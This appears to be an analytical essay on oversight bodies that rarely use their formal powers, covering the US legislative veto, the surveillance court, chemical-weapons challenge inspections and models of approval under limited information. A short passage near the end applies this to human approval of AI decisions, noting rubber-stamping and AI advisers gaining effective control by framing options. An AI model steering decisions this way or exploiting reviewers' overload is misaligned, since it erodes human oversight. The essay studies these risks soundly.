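# Oversight bodies whose formal powers are rarely used

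## Formal power and real power

An oversight body is a group with the right to stop, delay or review other people's decisions. Parliaments, hospitals, public agencies and companies all have such bodies, and many of them rarely use their strongest powers. Some people conclude that such a body is so well respected that nobody sends it a bad proposal, and others that it approves whatever it is sent.

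Formal power is a body's right, under a law, charter or contract, to decide, block, delay or review. Real power is the effect a body has on decisions, whether or not it acts. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole, makes nearly the same distinction between the right to decide and effective control over decisions. Real power as defined here is a little broader, because it includes effects that fall well short of control.

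### Kinds of formal power

A veto is a formal power to stop a decision that others have proposed. A legal requirement for a body's consent also lets it stop a decision, but the default rule is different. If the body does nothing, the proposal fails, whereas under a veto it would go ahead.

From 1940, the US Attorney General could suspend a person's deportation, and the suspension stood unless both houses of Congress voted against it. In 1948 Congress reversed the rule, so that a suspension failed unless both houses voted for it. The Supreme Court later wrote that the new rule proved almost as burdensome as the old practice of passing a separate private bill for each person.

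A power of delay lets an oversight body postpone an action but not block it. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) describes the usual American form, the "report-and-wait" requirement. An agency must tell Congress what it plans and then wait for a set period, such as 45 days, while legislators decide whether to pass a law against the plan or pressure the agency informally.

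The power to delay a decision can be as coercive as the power to veto it. In 1986 Congress transferred Washington's two airports to a new regional authority and gave a Board of Review, made up of nine members of Congress, a veto over the authority's decisions. After the Supreme Court struck down the veto, Congress replaced it with a right to make recommendations. If the authority rejected a recommendation, it had to report to Congress and wait 60 legislative days before acting, which could take six months according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Controls of Agency Decisions* (2005). A federal appeals court found that the board still held federal power unlawfully, because it could delay the authority's plans.

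Other federal courts upheld a pause on government contracts while the Comptroller General, an officer of Congress, considers a losing bidder's protest. The appeals court in the airports case pointed to two differences between that pause and the Board of Review's power to delay decisions. A bidder has to trigger the contract pause, while the board could start a delay itself. Contracting officials can also override the pause in compelling circumstances, but the airports authority could not override the board's delay.

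Powers of appointment and removal influence the people who make decisions, while powers of inquiry affect what outsiders can find out. Both vary a lot in force. Garvey and Sheffner (2021), of the Congressional Research Service, note that impeachment and removal, Senate consent to appointments and committee subpoenas can all have legal consequences. A House resolution of inquiry, by contrast, may not bind anyone and may depend on persuasion. An oversight body may therefore have many formal powers but few that can compel anyone to comply.

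### Three kinds of body

A review board examines other people's proposals or decisions and approves, rejects or comments on them. For example, researchers need approval from a hospital's research ethics committee before they start an experiment on people. Many review boards see only the cases that others send them.

An upper chamber is the second house of a parliament, such as the British House of Lords or the Canadian Senate. Its members are often appointed or indirectly elected, and it reviews bills that usually start in the elected lower house. It can reject bills in some countries but only delay them in others.

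A multi-stakeholder council divides its seats among groups with different interests in the same decisions, such as companies, governments, users and campaigners. Its rules usually require a set number or share of members to agree before it can use a power. Getting the groups to agree may be harder than persuading any one of them.

### Four records that look alike

An oversight body whose annual count of blocked decisions has always been zero may have any of four quite different histories.

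An oversight body may never meet, perhaps because nothing has triggered a meeting or because its members have stopped bothering to hold one. The effect of its silence depends on the default rule. Under the US Geological Survey's budget manual, for instance, certain requests to a congressional committee count as approved if the committee doesn't object within 30 days. But the Congressional Research Service found that in many such cases agencies phone and ask rather than rely on the silence.

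An oversight body that meets and approves everything leaves more evidence than one that never meets, but its votes alone don't show how much influence it has. The airports' Board of Review considered the master plan for National Airport and voted not to disapprove it. That vote could mean that the plan was sound, that the airport's directors had already trimmed it with the board in mind, or that the board barely looked at it.

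A body may also use its power to refuse and then be overridden, as when two thirds of each house of Congress vote to set aside a president's veto. The refusal has no effect because of the override, so it would be a mistake to count the body as passive.

Finally, a body may be unable to act because it has too few members, usually fewer than its quorum, the minimum number who must be present for a valid decision. Its inaction then does not reflect a judgment on the proposals before it. Drafters can decide whether all proposals go ahead or are blocked while the body cannot act. The 1986 airports law dealt with a similar problem. If a court order stopped the Board of Review from working, the airports authority could take none of the actions that it had to submit to the board.

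### The legislative veto

All four of these bodies have formal power but may lack real power. A body can also have real power without formal power, and the best-documented example comes from the American legislative veto.

A legislative veto is a clause in a statute that lets Congress, one of its houses or even a single committee cancel an executive act by a vote. The cancellation does not require a new law, so the president cannot veto it. Fisher (1993), in *The Legislative Veto*, argues that presidents wanted these clauses. Herbert Hoover asked Congress to let him reorganise the government by executive order, and in 1932 Congress agreed on condition that either house could cancel an order within 60 days. This helped Hoover because his opponents could not amend his plans, filibuster them or hold them up in committee, and an order took effect if neither house acted. After losing that year's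 election, he issued eleven orders, and the House rejected all of them in January 1933.

Over the next fifty years Congress put legislative vetoes into hundreds of statutes. A challenge to one that covered suspended deportations brought the legislative veto before the Supreme Court.

Jagdish Rai Chadha, born in Kenya and holding a British passport, had come to the United States as a student and stayed after his visa expired in 1972. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, but the law then let either house of Congress cancel a suspension on its own. The Attorney General sent Congress a list of 340 suspensions, and the House rejected six (under 2 percent), including Chadha's. The House does not appear to have studied these cases carefully. A subcommittee chairman introduced the resolution on 12 December 1975, and the House voted on it four days later, before the text had been printed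 or the other members had seen it.

Chadha challenged his deportation order, and the immigration service, which would have had to carry it out, agreed that the veto was unconstitutional. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled for him. It reasoned that the House vote was lawmaking because it changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress. Without the vote, Chadha would have stayed. The Court held that the Constitution permits lawmaking only if both houses pass a measure and then present it to the president.

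Justice Byron White, dissenting, counted nearly 200 other statutory provisions that the ruling would invalidate. He predicted that Congress would have to either write impossibly detailed laws or give its authority away. Two weeks later the Court applied the same rule to vetoes that required both houses and to vetoes over independent agencies.

### The approvals that outlived the ruling

Congress repealed some of its vetoes but kept writing new ones. Fisher counted more than 200 enacted between the ruling and 1993. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Vetoes After Chadha*, from 2005, put the number at more than 400, most of them requiring committee approval. A later survey cited by the Congressional Research Service found nearly 1,000 by the end of 2013. These separate counts may not use the same definition, so the rate of growth is uncertain, but none suggests that the practice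 was fading. *H.R. 8495*, a House spending bill introduced in April 2026, would still let the tax service move money between its accounts only "upon the advance approval" of the two Appropriations Committees.

Presidents regularly sign laws that require agencies to get approval from congressional committees, while declaring that they will treat these clauses only as duties to notify. Their own departments have often sought approval anyway. Many of these requests concern reprogramming, which means moving money from one purpose to another within a single budget account. In internal manuals that the Congressional Research Service collected in 2005, the Department of Transportation told its staff not to carry out a reprogramming until both appropriations subcommittees had approved it, and the Treasury supplied a model letter that opens by requesting approval.

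Two disputes from the 1980s show why the habit persists. In 1984 President Reagan objected to seven committee-approval clauses in a spending law, implying that agencies could ignore them. One such arrangement let NASA exceed its spending caps if the Appropriations Committees agreed. The House committee responded that it would repeal both its veto and NASA's permission to exceed the caps, which would have forced NASA to get a new act of Congress for each overrun. NASA's administrator, James Beggs, wrote to the committees proposing that Congress remove the caps and the veto from the statute. In return, NASA would promise by letter never to exceed the committees' figures without their approval.

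In 1987 the White House budget director told Congress that the committees' veto over transfers by AID, the foreign aid agency, was unconstitutional. The House committee threatened to repeal both the veto and the transfer authority, and the administration backed down. The budget director repeated the objection a year later, and this time Congress repealed both. AID regained the authority in 1989, but it had to notify the committees and wait 15 days before making a transfer. It knew that if it ignored an objection, it would probably lose the authority again.

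The appropriations committees have no enforceable right to refuse a particular transfer, but they write the spending bills, and Congress as a whole can refuse next year's money or attach conditions to it. Their real power over transfers therefore depends on Congress's formal power over future funding. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) describes agencies as having a strong incentive to heed the committees because a new spending law must pass every year.

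In one borderline case, a federal agency promised in its own regulations not to go ahead with certain property sales if a committee objected. An appeals court saw nothing unconstitutional in an agency binding itself this way. The committee's ability to block a sale could be called a formal power, although it came from the agency's regulations and not from an act of Congress.

The arrangement can fail. Between March and May 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Funding for Southwest Border Barriers*, the Pentagon reprogrammed $2.5 billion for barriers on the Mexican border over the objections of the House defence committees, departing from its own regulations. Court orders held up about half the money for a time. Congress imposed no new limits for the following year, and the Pentagon did it again, according to another Congressional Research Service report. Unlike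 AID, the Pentagon was not punished for its defiance. The two cases fit the idea that agencies defer when they expect to be punished for defiance, but they cannot prove that punishment made the difference, because they also differ in other ways, especially in how much the president wanted the money moved.

It is uncertain whether they still expect it. Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Tight 2026 Non-Defense Funding Rejects Trump's Proposed Deep Cuts*, from a policy institute opposed to those cuts, accuses the administration of reorganising agencies and withholding funds without congressional approval. By contrast, Federal News Network's *Congress pushes back on parts of DoD's acquisition reform agenda* (2026) reported that the Pentagon still lacked the broader freedom it had sought to move money without explicit approval. Appropriators had offered to handle its requests faster but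 left the thresholds for them unchanged.

Scholars and advocates disagree about how much Congress lost when the legislative veto became unlawful in 1983. *Reassessing the Legislative Veto*, an article in the *Journal of Legal Analysis*, argues that the veto had mattered less than lawyers assume and that Congress has since found effective workarounds. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dead Letter, Live Practice* (2025) also argues that Congress failed to use the veto effectively while it was lawful, and that committee vetoes still work. In Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto!!*, the law professor Jonathan Zasloff disagrees. His example is the president's emergency power over trade, which Congress could once have ended by a vote of both houses. Congress now has to pass a law, which the president can veto, and congressional leaders can say that trying is pointless.

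Both sides may be right about their own examples. A committee that controls an agency's annual budget has a substitute for the lost veto. A tariff raises money and does not depend on annual funding, so budget control gives a committee much less leverage over it. Zasloff himself doubts that restoring the veto would be enough when Congress is so deferential to the president.

The appropriations committees can get their way on some decisions they have no right to refuse, and a count of their lawful vetoes would miss this influence. By contrast, most of the bodies in the following sections have a written right to refuse but have seldom or never used it. What can be inferred from a record of no refusals?

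## Why an unused veto may still be working

A record of no refusals proves very little on its own. A veto that changes every proposal can leave such a record, and so can a veto that changes none. The common argument that an unused veto does nothing runs as follows:

1. The body has never used its veto.
2. A veto affects decisions only when its holder uses it.
3. So this veto has had no effect on decisions.

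The first premise is sometimes false because people count oversight too narrowly. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) found that the US Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than earlier scholars had assumed.

The second premise is weaker because it holds only if proposers would have sent the same proposals to a body with no veto. People who draft proposals usually know who can refuse them, and may write them differently as a result.

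### Anticipated reactions

In the 1930s the political scientist Carl Friedrich called this effect the rule of anticipated reactions. His example was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, who said in private that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Crowe took this to mean that the public had little influence. Friedrich replied that officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to possible moves. They rarely had to reverse a policy because they had already taken likely objections into account.

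This kind of influence can do harm. In 1914 the foreign secretary, Lord Grey, would not say clearly that Britain would fight alongside France and Russia, because he believed the cabinet would have to resign if he did. Some people later blamed his hesitation for the outbreak of the war. Friedrich counted this as parliamentary influence "of the most fatal sort", even though Parliament had not voted on anything.

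Friedrich's rule applies only when a person or group has reversed a decision at least once. He wrote that their influence then probably runs through the whole setting. Crowe's Venezuela case met this condition, but the rule gives no reason to assume that a body has influence if it has never refused anything.

An essay from AIER, an American economic research institute, treats the fact that nobody needs to use nuclear weapons as evidence of their power. No government has used one in combat since August 1945. But the United States had destroyed two cities by then, so nobody doubted that the weapons worked or that a government could bring itself to use them. When an oversight body has never refused a proposal, it is uncertain whether its veto would work and whether it could bring itself to use it.

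### A model of proposals and vetoes

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) presents a simple model of this kind of anticipation. One side makes a proposal, and the other can only accept it or refuse it and keep the status quo. The paper applies the model to local budget votes, in which officials propose a level of spending and voters either approve it or fall back on a default level. The worse the default is for the voters, the more spending they will accept to avoid it.

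Suppose a developer wants to build ten storeys on an empty site and the planning board wants four. If the board vetoes the plan, the site stays empty, so the status quo is zero storeys. Each side knows what the other wants and cares only about how far the result is from what it wants itself. If the board is indifferent between accepting and refusing a plan, it accepts.

The board's ideal is a four-storey building, so it dislikes an empty site as much as an eight-storey building. It will therefore accept any plan up to eight storeys and veto anything taller. The developer works this out and proposes eight, which the board accepts. Without the veto, the developer would have built ten, so the veto has removed two storeys even though the board has never used it.

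Now suppose that using the veto hurts the board as much as two storeys of unwanted height, perhaps because the mayor would retaliate. Refusing a plan leaves an empty site, which is four storeys from the board's ideal, so the board's total loss is six. A ten-storey building is also six storeys too tall. The board will accept anything up to ten, so the developer proposes ten and gets it. The board still has its veto in law, but the veto no longer restrains the developer.

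| Board's position | Tallest plan it accepts | Developer proposes | Vetoes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | Any | 10 | 0 |
| Veto costs nothing | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Veto costs 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Veto costs 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The number of vetoes in the last column never changes, so counting vetoes cannot show whether the power still has an effect. A veto can also weaken gradually. Each extra unit of cost lets the developer add one more storey, until the veto has no effect.

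A veto that has no effect on one proposer may still constrain another. If the developer had wanted twelve storeys, the board would have held the building to ten even at a cost of 2. A board that wanted a taller building than the developer did would gain nothing from its veto, because if the developer proposed two storeys, the board could only choose between two and none.

Even with a free veto, the board is no better off with eight storeys than with an empty site, because the developer has kept all the gains from the deal. An unused power can therefore change a decision substantially without making its holder better off than under the status quo.

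The model's assumptions are strong. Howard Rosenthal himself later wrote, in *The Setter Model* (2012), that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". One restriction is that the proposer gets a single attempt. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) lets the proposer make a series of offers to a group of voters, with each successful offer becoming the new status quo. Under fairly general conditions, the proposer ends up with its favourite outcome from any starting point. This result does not apply to the planning board if it acts as one person, because once the building has eight storeys, the board will refuse any more. But a board whose members want different things may be easier to lead, step by step, to a result it would have refused at the start.

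### Why presidents veto at all

The other strong assumption is that each side knows what the other will accept. If that were always true, nobody would use a veto, because nobody would send a proposal that was sure to fail. When vetoes do happen, it is probably because someone has misjudged or because one side wants to make a point.

The political scientist Charles Cameron studied this problem in *Veto Bargaining* (2000). He counted 434 presidential vetoes among more than 17,000 public bills that Congress passed between 1945 and 1992, or about 2.5 percent. Most of those bills were minor, but for the most important legislation passed when the president's opponents controlled Congress, the rate was about one in five.

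Cameron also found that presidents seldom threatened a veto when their own party controlled Congress. When a president did threaten one, Congress usually made concessions, which usually prevented the veto. After a veto, Congress often passed the bill again in a form closer to what the president wanted. In Cameron's account, a president may veto a bill he slightly prefers to the status quo, because Congress will then think him harder to please and offer more next time.

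Presidents veto important bills often enough for Congress to take a veto threat seriously. The presidency is therefore a good example of a latent power, but it provides little evidence that a body that has never used its veto has similar influence.

### The argument over a quiet Congress

Political scientists have debated the same problem in the case of Congress, which seemed to be doing almost nothing to oversee American regulatory agencies. In the 1970s many of them thought the agencies had escaped congressional control, because committees rarely held hearings on them and barely looked at their budgets or appointments.

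Weingast and Moran (1983) argued in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* that rare hearings and superficial routine checks fit congressional control of agencies just as well as they fit agency independence. If agencies obey because they fear Congress's "club behind the door", Congress should seldom need to hold hearings or check closely. Weingast and Moran therefore looked for other evidence. They had set out their argument for general readers a year earlier in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*.

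They chose the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law and which many people in the late 1970s considered the worst runaway agency. To measure what its overseers wanted, they used the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group, gives members of Congress. These scores alone correctly predicted 82 percent of senators' votes on FTC matters.

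Between 1964 and 1976, the FTC's choice of cases varied with the politics of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. When the subcommittee scored as more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and a smaller share under older laws such as those on fur and wool labelling.

In 1977, after the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it the year before. Its average score fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979, while the full Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. In 1979 senators attacked the FTC in public hearings, and over the next two years Congress stopped the FTC's plan to restrict advertising to children, along with several investigations. Weingast and Moran concluded that a new committee had reversed the old one's policy and the FTC had been too slow to adjust, not that Congress had finally regained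 control of the agency.

This is much better evidence than a count of hearings, but it has gaps. The statistical estimates end in 1976, just before the big turnover, so they can't be used to test whether the FTC's caseload followed the new subcommittee. Readers of Regulation, the magazine that had printed the shorter article, raised other objections. Paul Chassy, a law scholar, argued that one type of case declined because an FTC chairman had left, and another because the agency had turned from individual cases to general rules. Robert Katzmann, who had written a book on the FTC, objected that the study ignored the House and looked mostly at one Senate subcommittee, whose turnover coincided with better business lobbying and a wider loss of faith in regulation.

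The political scientist Terry Moe made the fullest criticism of the theory in 1987. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of unsigned student notes on his article, he argued that the theory showed how Congress could control an agency but gave no reason to expect that it would. He thought Congress's tools were clumsy, because cutting the budget of an agency that enforces a law too little makes it enforce the law even less, and a threat of new legislation is weak when Congress finds it so hard to legislate. Moe also thought that the FTC study had credited Congress with changes that President Nixon brought about. Nixon appointed two successive chairmen who removed political appointees and made the agency active, while many in Congress resisted losing the jobs.

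Weingast and Moran had already answered part of this in their reply to the letters. They agreed that officials showed a lot of initiative, but said the important question was which initiatives survived. On their theory, Congress leaves alone the agencies that please the relevant committees' constituents and blocks the others.

That answer doesn't address the possibility that the FTC and the subcommittee were both responding to something else. Whittington and Carpenter, in *Executive Power in American Institutional Development*, add that a legislature may stay quiet because it has given in. Congress goes along without getting what it wanted because the executive has its own sources of authority. In the planning example, the board would be accepting ten storeys because a refusal would do it too much harm.

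In *Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control*, McGrath (2012) models two reasons why committees hold few hearings: they agree with the agency, or hearings take too many resources. The model predicts that more disagreement will lead to more hearings only when the disagreement is large relative to the resources required. McGrath's data on 40 standing committees between 1947 and 2006 supported the general pattern. His result suggests first asking whether the overseer and the overseen want different things. If they don't, the overseer will have no reason to use even a power that works.

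Moe's objection seems right about Congress's silence. The FTC study is still some evidence that the agency paid attention to its overseers, because its cases changed when their views did, but the study doesn't show how much of that change was due to Congress.

### Tests for latent and dead power

Weingast and Moran were right to look for variation. The effect of an unused veto can be observed only when something around it changes, and there are four places to look for such changes.

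If an unused veto is working, proposers will cut or rewrite plans before submitting them to avoid a veto. Drafts, internal memos and comments from the body's staff may show this. The best evidence is a record that someone changed a draft because they expected an objection, since people also change drafts for many unrelated reasons.

A proposer may drop a plan after learning informally that it will fail. Official statistics often leave these cases out. Plans that nobody drafted because they expected them to fail are even harder to trace, so a count of withdrawals will usually understate the veto's effect.

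In the planning example, ending a free veto raises the building from eight storeys to ten, while ending the dead veto changes nothing. In real cases, the holder may find a substitute, as Congress did with its committee approvals after it lost the legislative veto in 1983, so a lack of change would not prove that the old veto had been dead.

**A change of holder.** Suppose a stricter board, which wants three storeys, replaces the old one. If vetoes are free, it will accept at most six, so proposals drop from eight to six. If a veto costs 4, both boards will accept ten, and proposals don't change. If a veto costs 2, it had no effect under the old board, but the new one will refuse anything above eight, so the veto now limits proposals. This test therefore shows whether the power can still work, but not necessarily whether it was working before.

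A body that fails one of these tests may still have power, especially if nobody kept the drafts that would show changes. But if its supporters cannot point to an altered plan, a withdrawn proposal or a response to a change in the body's membership, they are asking others to take its influence on trust. A veto may also weaken through long disuse, so an old success is weaker evidence than a recent one.

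### The surveillance court

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may wiretap or search people inside the United States suspected of working for foreign powers. It meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2013 that the court had refused 11 of more than 33,900 applications since 1979, and critics called it a rubber stamp.

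In 2013, Reggie Walton, then presiding judge of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, responded in letters to the Senate to critics of the court's high approval rate. He explained that the government normally sends a draft about a week before its final application. A staff lawyer reviews the draft and discusses it with the judge, who may ask for more information or indicate that he will not approve it. The government can then change the application or drop it. The published approval rate covered only final applications, so it did not show how many had been changed or dropped at the draft stage.

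Walton's staff then began counting how often the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes. From July to September 2013, this happened in 24.4 percent of the matters before the court, not counting corrections of typing errors.

Since a reform in 2015, the court system has published its own annual figures, and these include modifications and some drafts that the government withdrew. For 2018 they were:

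| Outcome | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted without changes | 985 | 74.7% |
| Modified | 261 | 19.8% |
| Refused in part | 42 | 3.2% |
| Refused in full | 30 | 2.3% |
| Total | 1,318 | 100% |

The court modified almost nine applications for every one it refused outright. Applications fell sharply over the next few years, so this ratio may not describe its current work. But it shows that the old count of refusals left out most of the court's interventions.

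The court therefore passes the tests on changes and withdrawals, but the totals don't show how large the changes were. A modification might protect hundreds of people or just shorten an order by a few weeks. The 2013 figure also came from the court itself, at a time when it was defending its reputation.

After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some international calls and emails without going to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. His willingness to take that legal risk suggests that the court's rules had been restricting surveillance. However, the executive was able to bypass the court for years.

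In January 2007 the administration placed the programme under the court's supervision, and one judge approved a new legal theory for it. A few months later the government applied to renew the orders with a nearly unchanged request, and a different judge, Roger Vinson, rejected the theory. The government needed another legal basis, so it went to Congress, which passed a more permissive law that August. This suggests that the court's power to refuse still constrained the government, at least in 2007.

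### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans its members from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Any member that suspects another of cheating may request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to any place on the suspect's territory. The suspect has no right to refuse, but it may shield secrets unrelated to the treaty.

The default rule strongly favours the member that requests an inspection, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. On paper, this is one of the strongest inspection powers in any arms treaty, but no member had requested such an inspection in the 28 years to 2025.

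Supporters of the power can argue that it deters cheating. A government that hides weapons risks an inspection within days, and one under suspicion has good reason to resolve doubts before anyone formally requests an inspection. The convention encourages members to try consultation first. Its inspectors also practise challenge inspections with the help of member states, which suggests that not everyone has given up on them.

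Sceptics can answer that the risks of requesting an inspection would deter members even when they seriously suspect a violation. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence and the accuser looks foolish. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned about the site, or face a request to inspect its own facilities. If the Council decides that a request was an abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay.

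Two states that cheated on the Chemical Weapons Convention provide some evidence about whether the threat of a challenge inspection deters violations. Libya joined in 2004 and hid some of its chemical weapons until a new government declared them in 2011. Syria joined in 2013, and the treaty organisation's own investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons after that date. The threat of an inspection did not deter either government. Suspicions about Syria were public and severe, but no member requested a challenge inspection.

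Members had other tools in Syria, including special investigation teams and the UN Security Council, so a challenge inspection might have added little. Nobody can count the governments that gave up a secret programme, or never started one, because they feared an inspection. Still, on this record the sceptics have the better case. They can point to two violations that the power failed to prevent, while its supporters have no public example of a government that changed its plans because of it. By Friedrich's own standard, they would need one such example to justify assuming influence. Other members would learn more about the power from a single request, even if the inspection found nothing, than they did from its first 28 years.

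## How lack of information turns review into approval

The planning board in the earlier example knew exactly how tall each building would be, but reviewers often know much less about what they are approving. If a body can't tell good proposals from bad ones, it may approve nearly all of them, even when a veto would have no downside for it.

### A model of approval in ignorance

Aghion and Tirole study this problem with a model of two parties. The principal has the right to decide, and the agent looks for projects on her behalf. The principal could be a board of directors and the agent the company's management, or they could be a thesis adviser and a student. The model has four steps:

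1. Several projects are possible, and at first they all look the same. At least one would be so bad for each party that neither would pick a project at random.
2. The agent investigates. With probability e he learns what every project would yield, and otherwise he learns nothing. The principal investigates at the same time and learns everything with probability E. Both choose how much effort to make, and a higher chance of success costs more.
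3. If the agent has learned the facts, he recommends the project he likes best.
4. If the principal has learned the facts, she picks the project she likes best. If she hasn't, she approves the agent's recommendation. If neither of them knows anything, nothing happens.

The principal gains B from her own favourite project and, on average, αB from the agent's favourite. The agent gains b from his favourite and βb from hers. The numbers α and β measure alignment, meaning how well one party does when the other gets its way. Both are above 0 and at most 1. If gP(E) and gA(e) are the costs of effort, the expected payoffs are:

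Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − gP(E)

Agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − gA(e)

The middle term of the principal's payoff is what she gets from approving without knowing the facts. This happens with probability (1 − E)e, the chance that the agent knows the facts and she doesn't. The agent then in effect decides, although the principal still has the right to refuse.

Each party adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. This gives two conditions, in which gP′ and gA′ are the costs of a small extra amount of effort:

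(1 − αe)B = gP′(E)

(1 − E)b = gA′(e)

The first condition explains why a principal checks less when she trusts the agent or expects him to be well prepared. If she learns nothing, she can still expect αeB from approving his recommendation, so knowing the facts adds only B − αeB. The second condition explains why the agent works less when the principal checks more. His work gets him his favourite project only if she is uninformed, because otherwise she chooses for herself.

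### Overload

Suppose B and b are both 1, the agent's cost is e²/2, the principal's cost is cE²/2, and α is 0.5. A higher c makes learning harder for the principal. The agent's condition becomes e = 1 − E, and substituting this into the principal's condition gives E = (1 − α)/(c − α).

| Outcome | c = 2 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal learns the facts (E) | 33% | 11% |
| Agent learns the facts (e) | 67% | 89% |
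| Agent in effect decides, (1 − E)e | 44% | 79% |
| Neither knows, so nothing happens | 22% | 10% |
| Agent's proposals that the principal overrules | 17% | 6% |
| Principal's payoff | 0.44 | 0.48 |

The row on overruling uses a special case in which α is the probability that both parties have the same favourite. When c rises from 2 to 5, the approval rate increases from 83 to 94 percent, although the principal's formal power does not change.

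More work has the same effect as a higher c. With this cost function, a principal who takes on two and a half times as many agents gives each one as little attention as if c had risen from 2 to 5. A body with part-time members and few staff probably has a high c too, which is one reason to ask how OpenAI's board is staffed.

Overload leaves this principal slightly better off, because the agent works harder when he expects her to approve. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should always overload its managers to some degree. An overloaded manager has no time to interfere, so the agent doesn't have to rely on a promise she would be tempted to break. But the gain depends on how closely their interests align, which α measures. If α is 0.2, the same rise in c cuts the principal's payoff from 0.31 to 0.24.

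The argument for overload is weaker still for an oversight body, whose main job is usually to catch bad proposals rather than encourage new ones. Aghion and Tirole distinguish their model from cases such as tax evasion and embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong and more checking makes agents behave better.

*Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) questions whether checking discourages agents even when they are searching for new ideas. In the model, the principal investigates an idea the agent has found and may reject one that would have hurt them both. The paper's example is Steve Jobs, who once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before approving one. Apple's designers often said his interventions motivated them.

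Examiners at the American patent office spend an average of 19 hours on an application, and they get less time when they are promoted, which makes it possible to test how overload affects reviewers. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through a series of promotions. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), examiners at a senior grade had a 29 percent higher grant rate than examiners at a much lower grade.

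The study followed the same examiners over time, so it is hard to argue that the senior ones had always been more lenient. Promoted examiners' greater experience would not explain why the extra patents were weak, although it might help them recognise good applications faster and so grant more patents.

People who approve AI systems' decisions may face the same pressure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that human approval of each decision becomes rubber-stamping at high volume. Lack of time is only part of the problem. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI advisers, and argues that a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can gain effective control while managers keep the right to sign off. Giving managers more material may not help much, since *Designing Human-AI Collaborative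 Science* (2026) notes that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI.

### Urgency

Aghion and Tirole also consider a principal who can start checking only after she receives a proposal, when each day of checking leaves the project less time to earn money. Suppose a product will be obsolete in 30 days, α is again 0.5, and each day of checking gives her roughly a 10 percent chance of learning the facts. Ignoring interest, she should check for up to 20 days, then approve the product if she still hasn't learned the facts. If the product will be obsolete in 10 days, she should approve it without checking.

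Drug regulators seem to behave similarly near deadlines. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that decisions at the US Food and Drug Administration clustered just before legal deadlines. Drugs approved then had higher rates of later safety problems, including market withdrawals and severe warnings. However, difficult drugs may take longer to review, so they might have ended up near the deadline anyway.

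That objection has less force against *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021), which examines dates with no legal significance. Approvals surged in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. In data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64 percent of approvals came in December, more than twice an even monthly share. Drugs approved before these informal deadlines had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. It is hard to see why riskier drugs would be ready at the end of a month, so hurried review seems the more likely explanation, although the data can't rule out others.

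### Other reasons for approval

Several superiors together may check less than a single superior would. If they share the profits equally, each bears the full cost of her own checking but gets only part of the benefit. More people are checking, but with the quadratic costs used above, Aghion and Tirole find that the weaker incentive outweighs the larger number and the agent gains control. If the superiors want different things, the result depends on the voting rule. A refusal may become more likely when each has a veto, but under more collegial rules the agent may be able to play them off against each other.

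Paying agents by results can also reduce checking. An agent with a share of the profits works harder to find a good project, so the principal has less to gain from learning about it herself. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s, where head office paid little attention to the managers of its mature businesses and relied on budgets and bonuses. It was much more involved in high-tech businesses, whose results were harder to measure.

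The agent may also prefer to keep the principal ignorant. He gets βb on average if she learns the facts and b with probability e if she doesn't, so he gains from helping her only if β is greater than e. In the example with c = 2, e is 0.67, so an agent with a β of 0.5 does better by keeping quiet. More time won't help a reviewer much if the proposer controls most of the useful information and has a reason to hide it.

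A principal who fully understands a proposal may still let it pass because she wants a reputation for intervening only when it matters, so that agents keep bringing her ideas. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this restraint from rubber-stamping.

### When ignorance is a reason to refuse

Aghion and Tirole assume that an uninformed principal does at least as well by approving as by refusing. They acknowledge in a footnote that her formal power becomes entirely ineffective only because of this assumption. Orzach and Quist similarly assume that both parties would approve an idea if they learned nothing more about it.

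An oversight body that can't tell good proposals from bad ones shouldn't approve them all if a bad one could do enough damage. Suppose 99 of every 100 proposals each bring a benefit of 1 and the other causes a loss of L. Approving all 100 is better than refusing them all only if L is less than 99. If the bad proposal could kill thousands of people, the body should refuse them all until it knows more.

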